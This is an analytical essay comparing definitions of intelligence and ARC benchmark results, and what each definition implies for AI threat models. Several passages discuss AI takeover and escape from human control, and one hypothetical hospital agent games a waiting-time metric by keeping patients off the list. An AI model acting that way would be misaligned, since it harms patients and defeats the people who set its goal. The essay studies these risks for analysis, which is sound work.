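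If people choose the environments, universal intelligence becomes a family of measures, just as log loss gives a different measure for each body of data. It then no longer provides a single scale for all minds. This matters less for a threat model, which is about how well an agent achieves goals in one world, with its people, computers and money. Researchers can study that without deciding how much weight to give other environments, such as mazes.

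### Versions without the formula

Most people who argue about AI risk use an informal version of the goal definition. These versions differ on whose goal counts and whether using fewer resources makes a system more intelligent.

In two 2008 essays, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed measuring the ability to achieve goals in bits. His measure takes the number of possible outcomes that the agent would like at least as much as the one it got, and divides it by the total number of possible outcomes. The result is the chance of doing at least as well by luck. The agent's optimization power in bits is the number of times 1 must be halved to reach that chance. Suppose that Ben, the student who gets to class on time by running or finding a lift, could spend the hour before school in 64 equally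 likely ways, and only two of them get him there on time. His chance of being on time by luck is 2/64, or 1/32, so arriving on time takes 5 bits. An agent with 20 bits can achieve a goal that only about a millionth of the possible outcomes satisfy.

The number of bits depends on a baseline, much as Υ depends on a reference machine. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of such proposals, specifies the baseline as a "default distribution", which can represent the outcomes expected if nobody acted. If a neighbour drives past every morning and usually offers Ben a lift, his arriving on time is no longer improbable, so it counts for fewer bits.

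The method also needs a way to identify an agent's preferences, because almost any behaviour looks successful if the observer invents the preference afterwards. Yudkowsky's test is whether attributing goals to the agent makes predictions shorter. Saying that a coin wants to land heads adds nothing if "it always lands heads" predicts just as well. Attributing a goal to a strong chess program does help, because an observer who cannot guess its next move can still predict that it will win.

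Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", and proposes measuring it by dividing bits of optimization by the resources used. On this view, evolution is stupid by human standards because it takes so much time and so many organisms to produce a butterfly, even though human engineers can't build one. Legg and Hutter disagree, arguing that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Ordinary usage seems to favour them, since few people would call a pocket calculator cleverer than a mathematician just because it uses less energy. But dividing by resources does keep a slow exhaustive search from counting as highly intelligent.

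Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses "intelligence" to mean something closer to a mental skill, "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This definition doesn't require results, so a prisoner who plans a perfect escape but never gets the chance to try it is as intelligent as one who gets away. Bostrom also excludes good sense from the definition. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Some philosophers would call that irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be excellent at getting what he wants, and that this is the ability to consider when predicting what a system will do. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, argues that "intelligence" itself has too many connotations and that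 "efficiency" would be a better word.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a "standard model" of AI, in which people supply a machine's objectives and the machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve them. He accepts that this describes the field, but he does not think AI should be built this way, because people cannot write down everything they care about. King Midas, for example, asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. Russell would rather build machines that are uncertain about what people want and keep learning it from how people behave. Someone can therefore define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without wanting to build machines that pursue a fixed goal.

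*Reward is enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, makes the bolder claim that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce the abilities that people associate with intelligence. To get as much food as possible, a squirrel has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and deal with other squirrels. This is a hypothesis about how abilities arise, so evidence could count against it, whereas a definition only needs to be useful. Today's leading models don't test it cleanly, because they learn to predict text before they learn from rewards.

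*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, splits the work of intelligence into predicting the world and steering it. Their online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, keeps the two apart because only predictions have an objective score. There is one reality to check predictions against, so two excellent predictors with the same information will largely agree. Two excellent steerers may still disagree because they can have different goals. If Alice likes pepperoni pizza and Bob likes pineapple, a pineapple pizza is a failure for Alice and a success for Bob, so judging how competent either of them is requires knowing what they were trying to get.

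Yudkowsky and Soares support the split with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The theorem shows, roughly, that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways behaves as if they had a set of probabilities and a "utility function", a scale of how much they value each outcome. Evidence can correct the probabilities, but the theorem puts no limit on which outcomes they can value.

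### Why a wrong goal gets worse with ability

Under all these versions, a more intelligent system has more control over outcomes, at least if it gets the chance to act. As Bostrom puts it, a more intelligent agent has more "cognitive resourcefulness" for pursuing whatever goal it has. People who define intelligence this way therefore worry more that a capable system will succeed at the wrong thing than that it will fail.

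Suppose a hospital asks an AI agent to cut its recorded waiting times, and 32 of the 1,024 possible plans would cut them substantially. Thirty of those plans treat patients sooner, but the two that cut the recorded times most keep patients off the list. An agent with 5 bits of optimization power in effect picks at random from the 32, so patients benefit 15 times out of 16. An agent with 9 bits picks one of the top two, so patients are worse off every time. The instruction is equally flawed in both cases, but it does harm less often with the weaker agent because that agent is worse at following it.

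More training does not automatically correct the flaw. As Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement puts it, "Accuracy converges; steering does not." More data and computing power will tend to fix a wrong forecast, because new observations expose the error. They will not fix a wrong goal, because an agent that achieves it has made no mistake by its own standard. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think developers can avoid the problem by building a pure predictor either, since predicting difficult things requires designing experiments and choosing what to think about, which are kinds of steering. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they conclude that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI.

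The hospital example depends on the harmful plans ranking highest. If the two top-ranked plans had also been the best for patients, the stronger agent would have been safer than the weaker one. A goal can also be wrong harmlessly, for instance by being too modest. The definition therefore supports a conditional claim, that if a goal and its author's wishes differ for the highest-ranked plans, greater ability makes the difference more dangerous. How often they differ and whether developers would notice in time are empirical questions.

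### Does the definition turn intelligence into power?

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares have built "their conclusion into their premise". If intelligence includes steering the world, every sufficiently intelligent system shapes the world, and the danger follows from the definition. The article points out that an economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a traffic jam without being able to clear it. Steering also requires feedback, memory, persistent goals and some means of acting.

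Yudkowsky and Soares answer the charge of circularity in their supplement, where they say they have no problem with other people defining intelligence differently: "Words are just words." Yudkowsky had made the same point in *Optimization*. The argument needs only a "powerful optimization process", and a machine that wiped out humanity would be just as deadly if it were "not really intelligent". This is a good answer, because anyone who dislikes the definition can replace "intelligent" with "good at steering" without changing the argument.

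With this substitution, evidence that AI is becoming more intelligent in some other sense, such as better exam results or lower log loss, no longer supports the argument unless it is also evidence of better steering. Someone who cites a model's mathematics scores to show that it is intelligent, and then uses the goal definition to infer that it will take charge of events, has changed the meaning of "intelligent" partway through the argument. Each item on Reason's list of what steering requires can be checked. A harness already gives a model memory, feedback and a means of acting. Whether training also gives it persistent goals is a separate question, which cannot be settled by choosing a definition.

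A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* asked what distinguishes optimization from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely things. A billionaire who wants a house by the sea can get one without being clever. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with raw bits, and dividing by resources is meant to remove the billionaire's advantage. A comment on another of his essays, *Aiming at the Target*, makes a similar distinction, saying that intelligence is the cleverness of the source code and power is the resources available to it. Legg and Hutter's measure also removes some of the advantage of having more resources. Every agent enters a given environment with the same money and tools, so inherited wealth cannot raise its score. A larger computer still can, because the measure does not penalize an agent for the computation it uses.

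The goal definition can separate intelligence from power, but intelligence is then a weaker guide to how dangerous an agent is. A mediocre agent in control of a power grid could do far more harm than a brilliant one with no access to anything. A threat model built on this definition has to cover both how well the agent turns resources into results and how it would get those resources.

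## Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills

Legg and Hutter were willing to call an enormous table of stored answers intelligent if it did well in enough situations. Under the skill-acquisition definition, the table has no intelligence, and the credit goes to whoever filled it in. The less a system has to be given before it becomes good at something new, the more intelligent it is. If Chloe learns in a week what takes Ana a year, Chloe ranks higher.

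The best-known version comes from the AI researcher François Chollet, who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he offers it as a target for people who want to build flexible machines and does not claim that it is the one true definition.

### Why skill alone does not count

In the 1970s, many researchers expected that a program would need general abilities, such as planning and learning, to play chess well, because people use those abilities when they play. Deep Blue played well without them, and its builders learned little beyond how to make a chess program. Chollet argues that skill is good evidence of intelligence only in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it using abilities that would also work on other tasks, whereas a machine can reach the same skill without them.

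One route is for the designer to build the answers in. In the 1960s the researcher Evans wrote a program that solved geometric analogies of the kind found in IQ tests, but Evans himself had worked out how to solve them. The other route is to acquire skill from large amounts of data. Chollet imagines a program that stores every situation it has seen in a video game along with a good move. In a new situation it looks up the most similar stored one and copies the move. With unlimited practice data this program could master any video game, but more data would never make it better at handling situations unlike those it had stored.

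His real-world example is OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top professionals. Within days of its public release, non-champion players found strategies that reliably beat it. It could also play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, whereas a strong human player can do well with a new character on the first try.

Chollet therefore counts a problem as new only if neither the system nor its developers have seen it before. He also distinguishes degrees of novelty. Recognising cats in new photographs takes much less flexibility than making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, which in turn takes less than learning a task that shares only abstract features with anything familiar.

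### The formula

Chollet's measure of a system's intelligence can be written as:

I = average over tasks T of [ ω × θ × Σ Pr(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

- T is a task from a chosen set, which Chollet calls the scope. To compare machines with people, he uses tasks that people can learn.
- θ (theta) is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω (omega) is the value that the evaluator places on reaching it.
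- C is a curriculum, the particular sequence of situations, responses and feedback that the system goes through in training, and Pr(C) is its probability. The sum covers only curricula that bring the system up to θ, so a system that learns the task half the time gets roughly half the credit.
- GD is generalization difficulty, or how far the test goes beyond the training. It is the fraction of the shortest adequate solution that is still missing if one has the system as it was before training and the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples.
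- P stands for priors, the fraction of the solution that the system already contained before training.
- E is experience, the relevant and new information that each step of training offered the system, added up and divided by the length of the solution.

Generalization difficulty is the least intuitive term. Suppose a program has to label points on a line, and in its training data −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The rule "true if above zero" fits both. If the test then includes −0.1 and the right label is "true", this short rule fails. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Chollet concludes that the simplest program that fits past data may discard information needed for future cases, so preparing for surprises takes a longer program.

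Chollet's measure of experience includes only the part of a course that a learner needs, so it is not a count of the examples the learner is given. If a fast learner gets all it needs from the first ten steps of a 100-step course, Chollet counts only those ten, whereas he counts all 100 for a slow learner that needs every step.

Suppose three systems grade melons equally well, and the shortest adequate solution is 1,000 bits long. Two of them start with 200 of those bits. The first needs ten examples, each containing 80 of the bits it lacks, and learns all of them. The second needs ten million examples. It learns so little from each that the next one still contains, on average, 40 bits it lacks, which adds up to 400 million bits over all the examples. The third system has the whole solution built in. If the test is equally far from the training for both learners, and the value and skill terms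 are the same for all three systems, the scores differ only in the last column.

| System | Examples | GD | P | E | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 10 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Slow learner | 10 million | 0.5 | 0.2 | 400,000 | 0.00000125 |
| Built-in solution | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A test of skill would rank the three systems equally, but on this measure the fast learner scores 400,000 times as high as the slow one. The table also slightly overstates the slow learner's score. Ten million melons probably include some very like those in the test, so the shortest program that fits them all might pass the test unchanged, and the generalization difficulty would then be close to zero.

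The result depends, though, on how much relevant information the examples contained, not on how many there were. Chollet deliberately does not penalise a system for irrelevant or repetitive data. If only ten of ten million examples had anything to do with melons, a system that learned from those ten would score as well as the fast learner. So a large training set is not enough to show that a language model has little intelligence in this sense. A critic also has to show that the model wasted relevant information.

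Like Legg and Hutter's formula, Chollet's can't be computed exactly, because it defines difficulty, priors and experience in terms of Kolmogorov complexity. Chollet avoids having to weight every possible environment by choosing the tasks openly. He argues that even human intelligence is specialised, since people are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map but do worse than a very simple rule when asked for the longest. Choosing the tasks means that the evaluator's values affect the score, through the scope and ω. The formula also leaves out time, energy, computing power and risk, which Chollet suggests adding where they matter.

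### Puzzles that assume only core knowledge

Since nobody can calculate priors, Chollet tried to make them roughly equal for people and machines. He relied on a theory from developmental psychology that people share a small set of innate assumptions, called Core Knowledge. According to this theory, people expect objects to hold together, to keep existing when hidden and to affect each other by contact, and they expect some things to be agents that pursue goals. They have a sense of small numbers and of basic geometry, such as inside and outside.

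The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now ARC-AGI-1) is a set of 1,000 puzzles that require no knowledge beyond these things, so they contain no words, arrows or pictures of familiar objects. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, "before" and "after". The test-taker must work out the rule and draw the "after" grid for a new "before". In one puzzle, a diagonal line grows until it meets a red obstacle and bounces off. Almost every puzzle has its own rule, and Chollet kept 200 of the puzzles secret, so that test-takers could not learn the answers through practice and developers could not program them in advance.

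ARC limits experience by giving only a few examples, but it does not measure how much experience a system needs, because it only scores answers as right or wrong. Chollet listed this among the test's weaknesses in 2019. He suggested letting the test-taker ask for examples until it could solve the puzzle reliably, and scoring it by how much feedback it used.

A second weakness appeared as AI developers became able to produce training data on a huge scale. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a model can generate millions of puzzles like those in the test, check its own solutions and train on the successful ones. The paper describes Google's Gemini 3 solving a puzzle in which numbers stood for colours. Nobody had told the model which number meant which colour or that the puzzle came from ARC, but its reasoning used the correct code, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta,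 so it had evidently learned from ARC material. Keeping the test puzzles secret offers little protection if a developer can train a model on enough similar ones.

### Games scored by the number of actions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 simple games, 110 of which are not public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use at most five keys, press an undo button and click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to experiment, work out what counts as winning and then plan how to win. To keep the games distinct, the designers checked whether one program that solved two games could be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs joined together. If so, the games were probably too alike.

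The score for a level is (h/a)², where h is the number of actions in a human baseline and a is the number the AI took. If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. The ratio h/a cannot exceed 1.15, so a lucky shortcut on one level cannot dominate the result. Later levels count for more because the first ones serve as a tutorial.

The baseline comes from 486 members of the public, who tried 414 candidate games at a testing centre in San Francisco. At least ten people attempted each game in the final set, and a game qualified only if at least two finished it. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player out of ten, as The Decoder reported, but later switched to the less demanding median.

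An online critic, momom2, compares this to "p-hacking", which means choosing a statistic to get the desired result. momom2 argues that the rules guarantee high human scores, penalize anything below them and hide superhuman performance. The criticism is partly right, because a game can count as "solvable by humans" even if most people fail to solve it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that only five of the 14 people who tried one of the public games completed every level. A person picked at random would therefore score well below 100%. But the rules treat all AI systems alike, and squaring does not change which of two systems does better on a level. The scores are more useful for comparing AI systems than as percentages of human intelligence.

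More fundamentally, counting actions measures only experience within the game. Chollet's formula also divides by priors, and in 2019 he wrote that such a test should not be used on AI systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes. A model trained on much of the internet has priors far beyond Core Knowledge. The score is still fair if none of that training helps with the games, but the Gemini episode shows how hard that is to ensure. The count also omits thinking, so an AI may reason at great length between moves without penalty.

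Human knowledge can also enter through the harness. Researchers at Duke University built a harness after studying a few of the public games. It raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize therefore keeps harnesses made for the games off its official leaderboard. It is less clear whether to exclude a harness that only preserves a model's earlier reasoning, like the one GPT-6 Astra used for its near-perfect score, because it adds memory, which people also use when they play, but no advice on how to play.

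### Adaptation under pressure, and the artificial scientist

The computer scientist Pei Wang has long defended a related definition. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* describes intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". An intelligent system must work with limited processing power, respond in real time and accept tasks that nobody prepared it for. A doctor in an emergency room works under all three conditions, while a program that sorts a list works under none of them, because it has a procedure that is certain to succeed and enough time to run it.

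Wang treats fixed ability as the opposite of intelligence, and calls it instinct in animals and computation in machines. Fixed abilities are often better. In a world that never changes, instinct is simpler and uses fewer resources, and in a completely chaotic world nothing works. Learning helps between those extremes, where the past is a useful but imperfect guide. His definition also excludes Hutter's AIXI, which has unlimited computing power and so never has to choose what to ignore.

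Unlike Chollet, Wang counts the attempt to adapt, not its success. On Wang's view, a system that revises its beliefs sensibly in light of experience is adapting even if the world then changes and the revision makes things worse. Crosby and Shevlin (2020) reply that success at tasks should count for somewhat more, as it does when people call an animal or a human expert intelligent. Their point seems right for threat models, since a system that always adapts but always fails poses little threat. Wang's book *A General Theory of Intelligence* partly accommodates this point by defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals with insufficient knowledge and resources.

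Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, builds on Wang and proposes setting the threshold for AGI at an "artificial scientist" that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Such a system would decide which questions matter, design experiments, learn cause and effect, and balance seeking new knowledge against using what it already knows. Bennett counts energy as well as data, so a system that learned from few examples but used a great deal of energy to do so would not be very adaptable.

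Bennett also objects that Chollet's measure, like Legg and Hutter's, treats intelligence as a property of software alone. A program's success also depends on the machine that runs it and the environment in which its results are judged. For example, a chess program that wins on a fast computer may lose on time on a slow one. Bennett would instead compare whole systems, counting A as more adaptable than B if A can complete every task that B can and some others. This removes the arbitrary reference machine but leaves many pairs unranked, such as a robot that can cook but not drive and one that can drive but not cook.

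### What holders of the definition conclude about risk

If developers can raise a model's skill by training it on more data, a high benchmark score may show only how well the data covered the benchmark. Bennett argued in 2025 that large language models would always struggle with novelty, because a novel problem is by definition one with few examples. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) argues more precisely that AI can reliably automate a task if the training data cover the knowledge it needs and there is a way to check the answers. For other tasks, people have to gather data and build checks one field at a time, which is slow and expensive.

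If intelligence is efficiency in acquiring new skills, benchmark scores overstate danger as well as progress. An AI that tried to escape human control would face people who changed passwords, cut cables and invented countermeasures that were not in its training data. It might fail like OpenAI Five, which beat the champions but then lost to amateurs who tried something odd. People who hold this view would worry much more if systems started needing less experience to learn something new than if they set another record score.

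ARC-AGI-3 at first seemed to support them, because the leading models scored below 1% when it launched in March 2026. Gregory Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that models often mistook a new game for a familiar one, such as Pac-Man, and could not correct the mistake. Lukas Donkers, one of the game designers, expected that only a completely new kind of system would master the games, and that a big laboratory would not manage it with money and computing power.

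GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score six months later, in September, is strong evidence against that forecast. Its training may have produced efficient learning, at least in small worlds with fixed rules, or the games may have tested efficient learning less well than their designers believed. In either case, the games are no longer evidence of a limit on what data-trained systems can do. The March scores were reassuring only as long as systems did poorly on the games, so anyone who worried less because of them should now worry more.

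Efficient learning would also make pre-release testing a weaker safeguard, because a model could pass the tests and pick up a dangerous skill the following week. Wang makes a similar point about regulation. He argues that the same rules cannot work both for systems whose behaviour is settled during design and for systems that get most of their knowledge, including moral knowledge, from experience after they start running. Certifying the second kind at release gives little information about the system a year later.

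### Do the tests measure more than a knack for puzzles?

Solving ARC's coloured-grid puzzles may be just another narrow skill, as chess turned out to be. Chollet himself calls his hopes for ARC "highly speculative", compares them to the old hopes for chess, and admits that nobody has shown that ARC scores predict success at anything else.

As supporting evidence, Chollet notes that people's scores on similar puzzles predict how well they do at other mental tasks. But this is weak support for a test of machines. Chollet himself rejects IQ tests for AI because they rest on assumptions about human test-takers that machines need not meet, and the correlation between puzzles and other abilities is one of those assumptions.

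A better reply is that the objection applies only to the tests and not to the definition, because researchers could measure learning efficiency in any field. Chollet suggests taking an AI trained on Dota 2 and counting how much practice it needs to become good at League of Legends, a similar game. Researchers could do the same with a newly invented programming language or the procedures of an unfamiliar office. A threat model that depends on fast learning needs this kind of evidence from the relevant field, such as how quickly a system learns to get around a new security measure. A score on ARC-AGI-3 is at best indirect evidence of how quickly a system learns in that field.

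### Can stored skill be dangerous without efficient learning?

An AI that had stored thousands of known software flaws could break into computers whose owners had not installed the updates, without learning anything new. It might have needed ten million examples to acquire this skill, but its makers would have to train it only once and could then copy it onto any number of machines, whereas human hackers each have to learn the skill themselves.

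The definition's supporters can accept all this. Chollet says measuring skill is perfectly appropriate when the task itself is what matters, as it is for someone assessing the risk of a particular attack. The two conditions that he and his colleagues set out in 2026 also imply that many cyberattacks should already be open to automation, because material about software flaws is plentiful and an attempted break-in provides its own check by either working or failing.

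They can add that stored skill is easier to defend against. Defenders can list the known flaws, test whether a model can exploit them, and then repair the flaws, which makes the stored skill much less useful. This helps when defenders have time to respond, but it helps less when the harm happens all at once or when repairs take years, as they often do in hospitals and power stations.

Low learning efficiency is a poor reason to dismiss the risk of misuse, because a person can choose a target that suits what the system already knows. It is a better reason to doubt threat models in which an AI has to outmanoeuvre people who keep changing their methods, but only if those people can recover from an initial failure and try something else.

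## How the three definitions are related, and how they can rank the same systems differently

An AI that breaks into computers using only a stored list of known flaws is good at achieving one kind of goal but bad at acquiring new skills. The definitions rate such a system differently, even though Solomonoff induction, Legg and Hutter's measure and Chollet's formula all depend on program length.

### From ideal prediction to ideal action

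*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) suggests that optimal intelligence may be no more than "optimal inductive inference combined with optimal decision making". Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) shows how to combine them. The result is AIXI, which adds a reward and a planner to Solomonoff induction. In each round, AIXI does the following:

1. It takes every program that could be the environment, meaning every program that receives actions and returns observations and rewards.
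2. It drops the programs that don't reproduce everything observed so far, and gives each of the others a weight of 2^(−n), where n is the program's length in bits.
3. For every possible plan, it calculates the total reward that each program would return up to some time horizon, and adds up these totals by weight.
4. It takes the first action of the plan with the highest sum, observes what happens and starts again.

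Suppose a machine has a green button, which has paid one coin at every press, and a red button that nobody has tried. Only two programs fit this history. In the 10-bit program the red button pays nothing, and in the 12-bit program it pays three coins. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the probabilities are 4/5 and 1/5. If only one press remains, green is worth 1 coin and red is worth 3 × 1/5 = 0.6, so AIXI presses green. If ten presses remain, pressing green every time brings 10 coins. Trying red first brings 30 coins with probability 1/5 and otherwise nine coins from going back to green, for an average of 13.2, so AIXI tries red.

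Without the reward, the system would have the odds for both buttons but no basis for choosing between them. Without the planner, it might consider only the next press and never try red. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that AIXI needs no separate rule for exploring, because it explores whenever the information is likely to lead to more reward later.

The reward is also easy to replace. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to a much wider range of goals. Someone who wanted the machine to keep its coins could reverse the reward and use the same predictions. Someone also has to choose the time horizon, which the mathematics of prediction does not supply.

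Acting is also harder than predicting because an agent may have to learn by trial and error. Suppose a lock has 10,000 possible codes. A predictor that sees the code once can predict it from then on, since the code contains only about 13 bits. An agent that has to guess the code learns from each failure only that the guess was wrong, and in the worst case it makes 9,999 wrong guesses. Hutter uses a similar puzzle to show that the guarantees for prediction do not apply to action. In another of his examples, the agent's first action leads either to permanent reward or to no reward ever again, and the agent cannot tell beforehand which. A good record of prediction is therefore weak evidence of how well a system would act in an unfamiliar environment.

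Nobody can run AIXI, because it depends on Solomonoff induction. Hutter describes a limited version that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time, but each extra bit of length doubles the computing time. AIXI itself considers only environments that a computer could simulate, and no computer can simulate AIXI. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), AIXI therefore does not consider any environment that contains a second AIXI.

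Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter and Legg, see a resemblance between AIXI and current practice, in that pretraining approximates AIXI's ideal predictor. AIXI would then add explicit planning. They leave open how far today's harnesses provide that planning and how far models learn it through reinforcement learning. AIXI gives a reason to think that better predictors could become better agents, but it does not show that pretraining alone produces better agents.

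### Does achieving goals require prediction?

AIXI shows that prediction can be used to achieve goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, conversely, an agent that can achieve a wide enough variety of multi-step goals must contain a predictive model of its environment, whatever its design or training.

The proof works by giving the agent a choice between goals. Suppose a sticky door opens on some fraction of pushes. A robot must commit to one of two goals, either that the door opens at least six times in ten pushes or that it opens fewer than six times. A competent robot picks the likelier goal. By repeating the choice with different thresholds, an observer can work out how often the door opens from the robot's choices alone, so the robot's behaviour must contain that information.

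The guarantee gets tighter as the goals get longer. If p is the true probability of an event, n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ (delta) is the fraction by which its success rate falls short of the best possible, the error in the recovered probability is at most √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). For an event with a probability of 1/2 and goals of 51 steps, the bound is 0.1 for a perfect agent and about 0.14 for one that succeeds half as often. An agent that can handle long goals must therefore contain a good model even if it often fails.

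Richens and colleagues also prove that there is no such guarantee for an agent that pursues only immediate results. Their theorem does not cover a program with a single fixed goal, and it assumes that the agent can get from any situation to any other, which rules out permanent mistakes. The original proof also assumes that the agent sees everything and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes both conditions, but the world model is less accurate when the agent acts at random.

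To achieve varied goals in an environment, a system must be able to predict that environment, though prediction alone is not enough to achieve anything there. The system doesn't need to predict other environments equally well. A robot that can run a hospital ward must be able to predict the ward, but it may still have a very high log loss on French poetry.

### A level and a rate

Log loss and Legg and Hutter's measure both indicate how well a system performs. Chollet's formula divides by the knowledge and experience the system needed to reach that performance, so it is closer to a rate.

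Suppose two untrained predictors read the same manual. The first needs 100 bits for each of the first 50 pages and 10 bits for each page after that. The second needs 100 bits for each of the first 10 pages and 20 bits for each page after that. By page 100, the first is the better predictor, since it needs half as many bits per page. But it has used 5,500 bits in total and the second only 2,800, because the second learned much faster. The first has the lower total only if the manual is longer than 370 pages.

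Someone who holds the prediction definition can reward fast learning by counting a system's prediction error, in bits, from the first page it reads, as prequential coding does. This brings the definition close to Chollet's, though Chollet's also penalises what a system knew beforehand.

Much confusion comes from comparing a finished model with a method of learning. Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with a model's whole design and training procedure, scored over its lifetime. Chollet also attributes intelligence to the process that produces a skill, not to the skill itself. Two people can therefore agree that a model is very capable and that the procedure behind it learns slowly, yet disagree about whether the system is intelligent because one is judging the model and the other the procedure.

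At the theoretical limit, ability and learning speed largely go together. Solomonoff induction makes the fewest prediction errors on average over all computable environments, so the ideal predictor is also an extremely fast learner, and AIXI uses it to make predictions. Real systems have limited computing power and training data, so they can do well by one definition and badly by another.

### Solving puzzles by compressing them

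Chollet designed ARC puzzles to measure skill acquisition, so they offer a practical test of how closely it is linked to compression. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) describes CompressARC, which trains a new network from scratch for each puzzle, using only that puzzle.

The network has to turn random noise into the complete set of grids, including the missing answer. Training reduces the total number of bits needed to specify the noise and to correct the network's errors on the grids that the puzzle shows. Errors in the missing grid add no bits because the program has no answer to check against, so the network fills that grid with whatever follows from its compact description of the others.

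In one puzzle, the colour of each box depends on its direction from the centre. After 50 training steps, the network had copied the lines between the boxes. By step 200 it was filling the spaces with blobs of colour, and by step 350 it had matched the colours to the directions. In the end, it reproduced the puzzle using the positions of the lines and a table of colours and directions, much as a person might describe the rule.

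CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles with only 76,000 adjustable weights. Chollet and colleagues report that each puzzle took about 20 minutes on a single RTX 4070, a consumer graphics card. A conventional network, also trained on one puzzle at a time, solved 0.75%. This is good evidence that compression can produce skill from very little data, but Liao and Gu also built in a lot of knowledge. They made the network treat rotated or recoloured puzzles alike, and used the public training puzzles to improve its design. Under Chollet's formula, that knowledge counts as priors and lowers the score.

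AlexNot, the rule-searching program by Case and Danger, scored 13.33% on public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. ARC Prize lists the top three entries in its 2025 contest at 24.0%, 16.5% and 12.6%, each costing $0.20 per puzzle, more than 5,000 times as much. The scores are only loosely comparable because the contest used private puzzles. Combining AlexNot with the winning neural network brought the contest score to 31.53%, so the two methods evidently solve partly different puzzles.

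A third system, described in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, is a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Vakde trained it from scratch on ARC puzzles, and the 67 cents covers both the training and the answers to all the puzzles. The model scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. When Vakde trained it on each puzzle separately, as Liao and Gu do, its ARC-AGI-1 score fell to 20%, the same as theirs. The score fell to 24% when the network received each cell's position as a place in a single line instead of a grid, so built-in structure again made a large difference.

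Vakde's results also include a small case in which a newer model predicted less well than its predecessor but scored higher on the puzzles. The newer model no longer trains to predict the "before" grids, and its log loss was worse on both the training and the test data. Vakde had argued in *Why all ARC-AGI solvers fail today (and how to fix them)* that compressing each available source of puzzle data would raise scores. Many other things changed between the two models, so this result doesn't refute that argument, but it does show that a lower log loss doesn't always mean a better puzzle-solver, even within one line of models.

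The success of these programs creates a problem for Chollet's formula. The formula gives no credit for a task when the shortest program that fits the training examples also passes the test, because the task then has no generalization difficulty. So if compressing a puzzle is enough to solve it, solving it should hardly count as intelligence. A defender can reply that these programs search only a small, carefully designed set of descriptions, so their success doesn't show what the shortest possible program would do. That seems a fair reply, but it makes the credit for solving a puzzle depend on a quantity nobody can compute.

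### Three systems in different orders

Three imagined systems show how much the rankings can differ. The first, a forecaster, gives excellent probabilities for anything people write or measure, but it needed a vast amount of data to learn to do so, and it never acts. The second, a trading program, beats every rival in one electricity market by following fixed rules that its designers wrote. The third, a fast learner, knows almost nothing yet but can master an unfamiliar tool in an hour.

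| | Forecaster | Trading program | Fast learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction definition | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| Goal definition, counting only the market | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Goal definition, counting many environments | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| Skill-acquisition definition | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Main risk | People or programs act on its forecasts to do harm | It does damage in the one place where it works | It picks up dangerous skills after testing |

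The goal definition has two rows because the ranking depends on which environments are included. The trading program does better in its own market, where the fast learner would lose money at first. Across many unfamiliar environments, the fast learner soon overtakes it, so the goal definition ranks the fast learner first, as the skill-acquisition definition does. The two definitions rank systems differently mainly when someone judges a system on familiar tasks.

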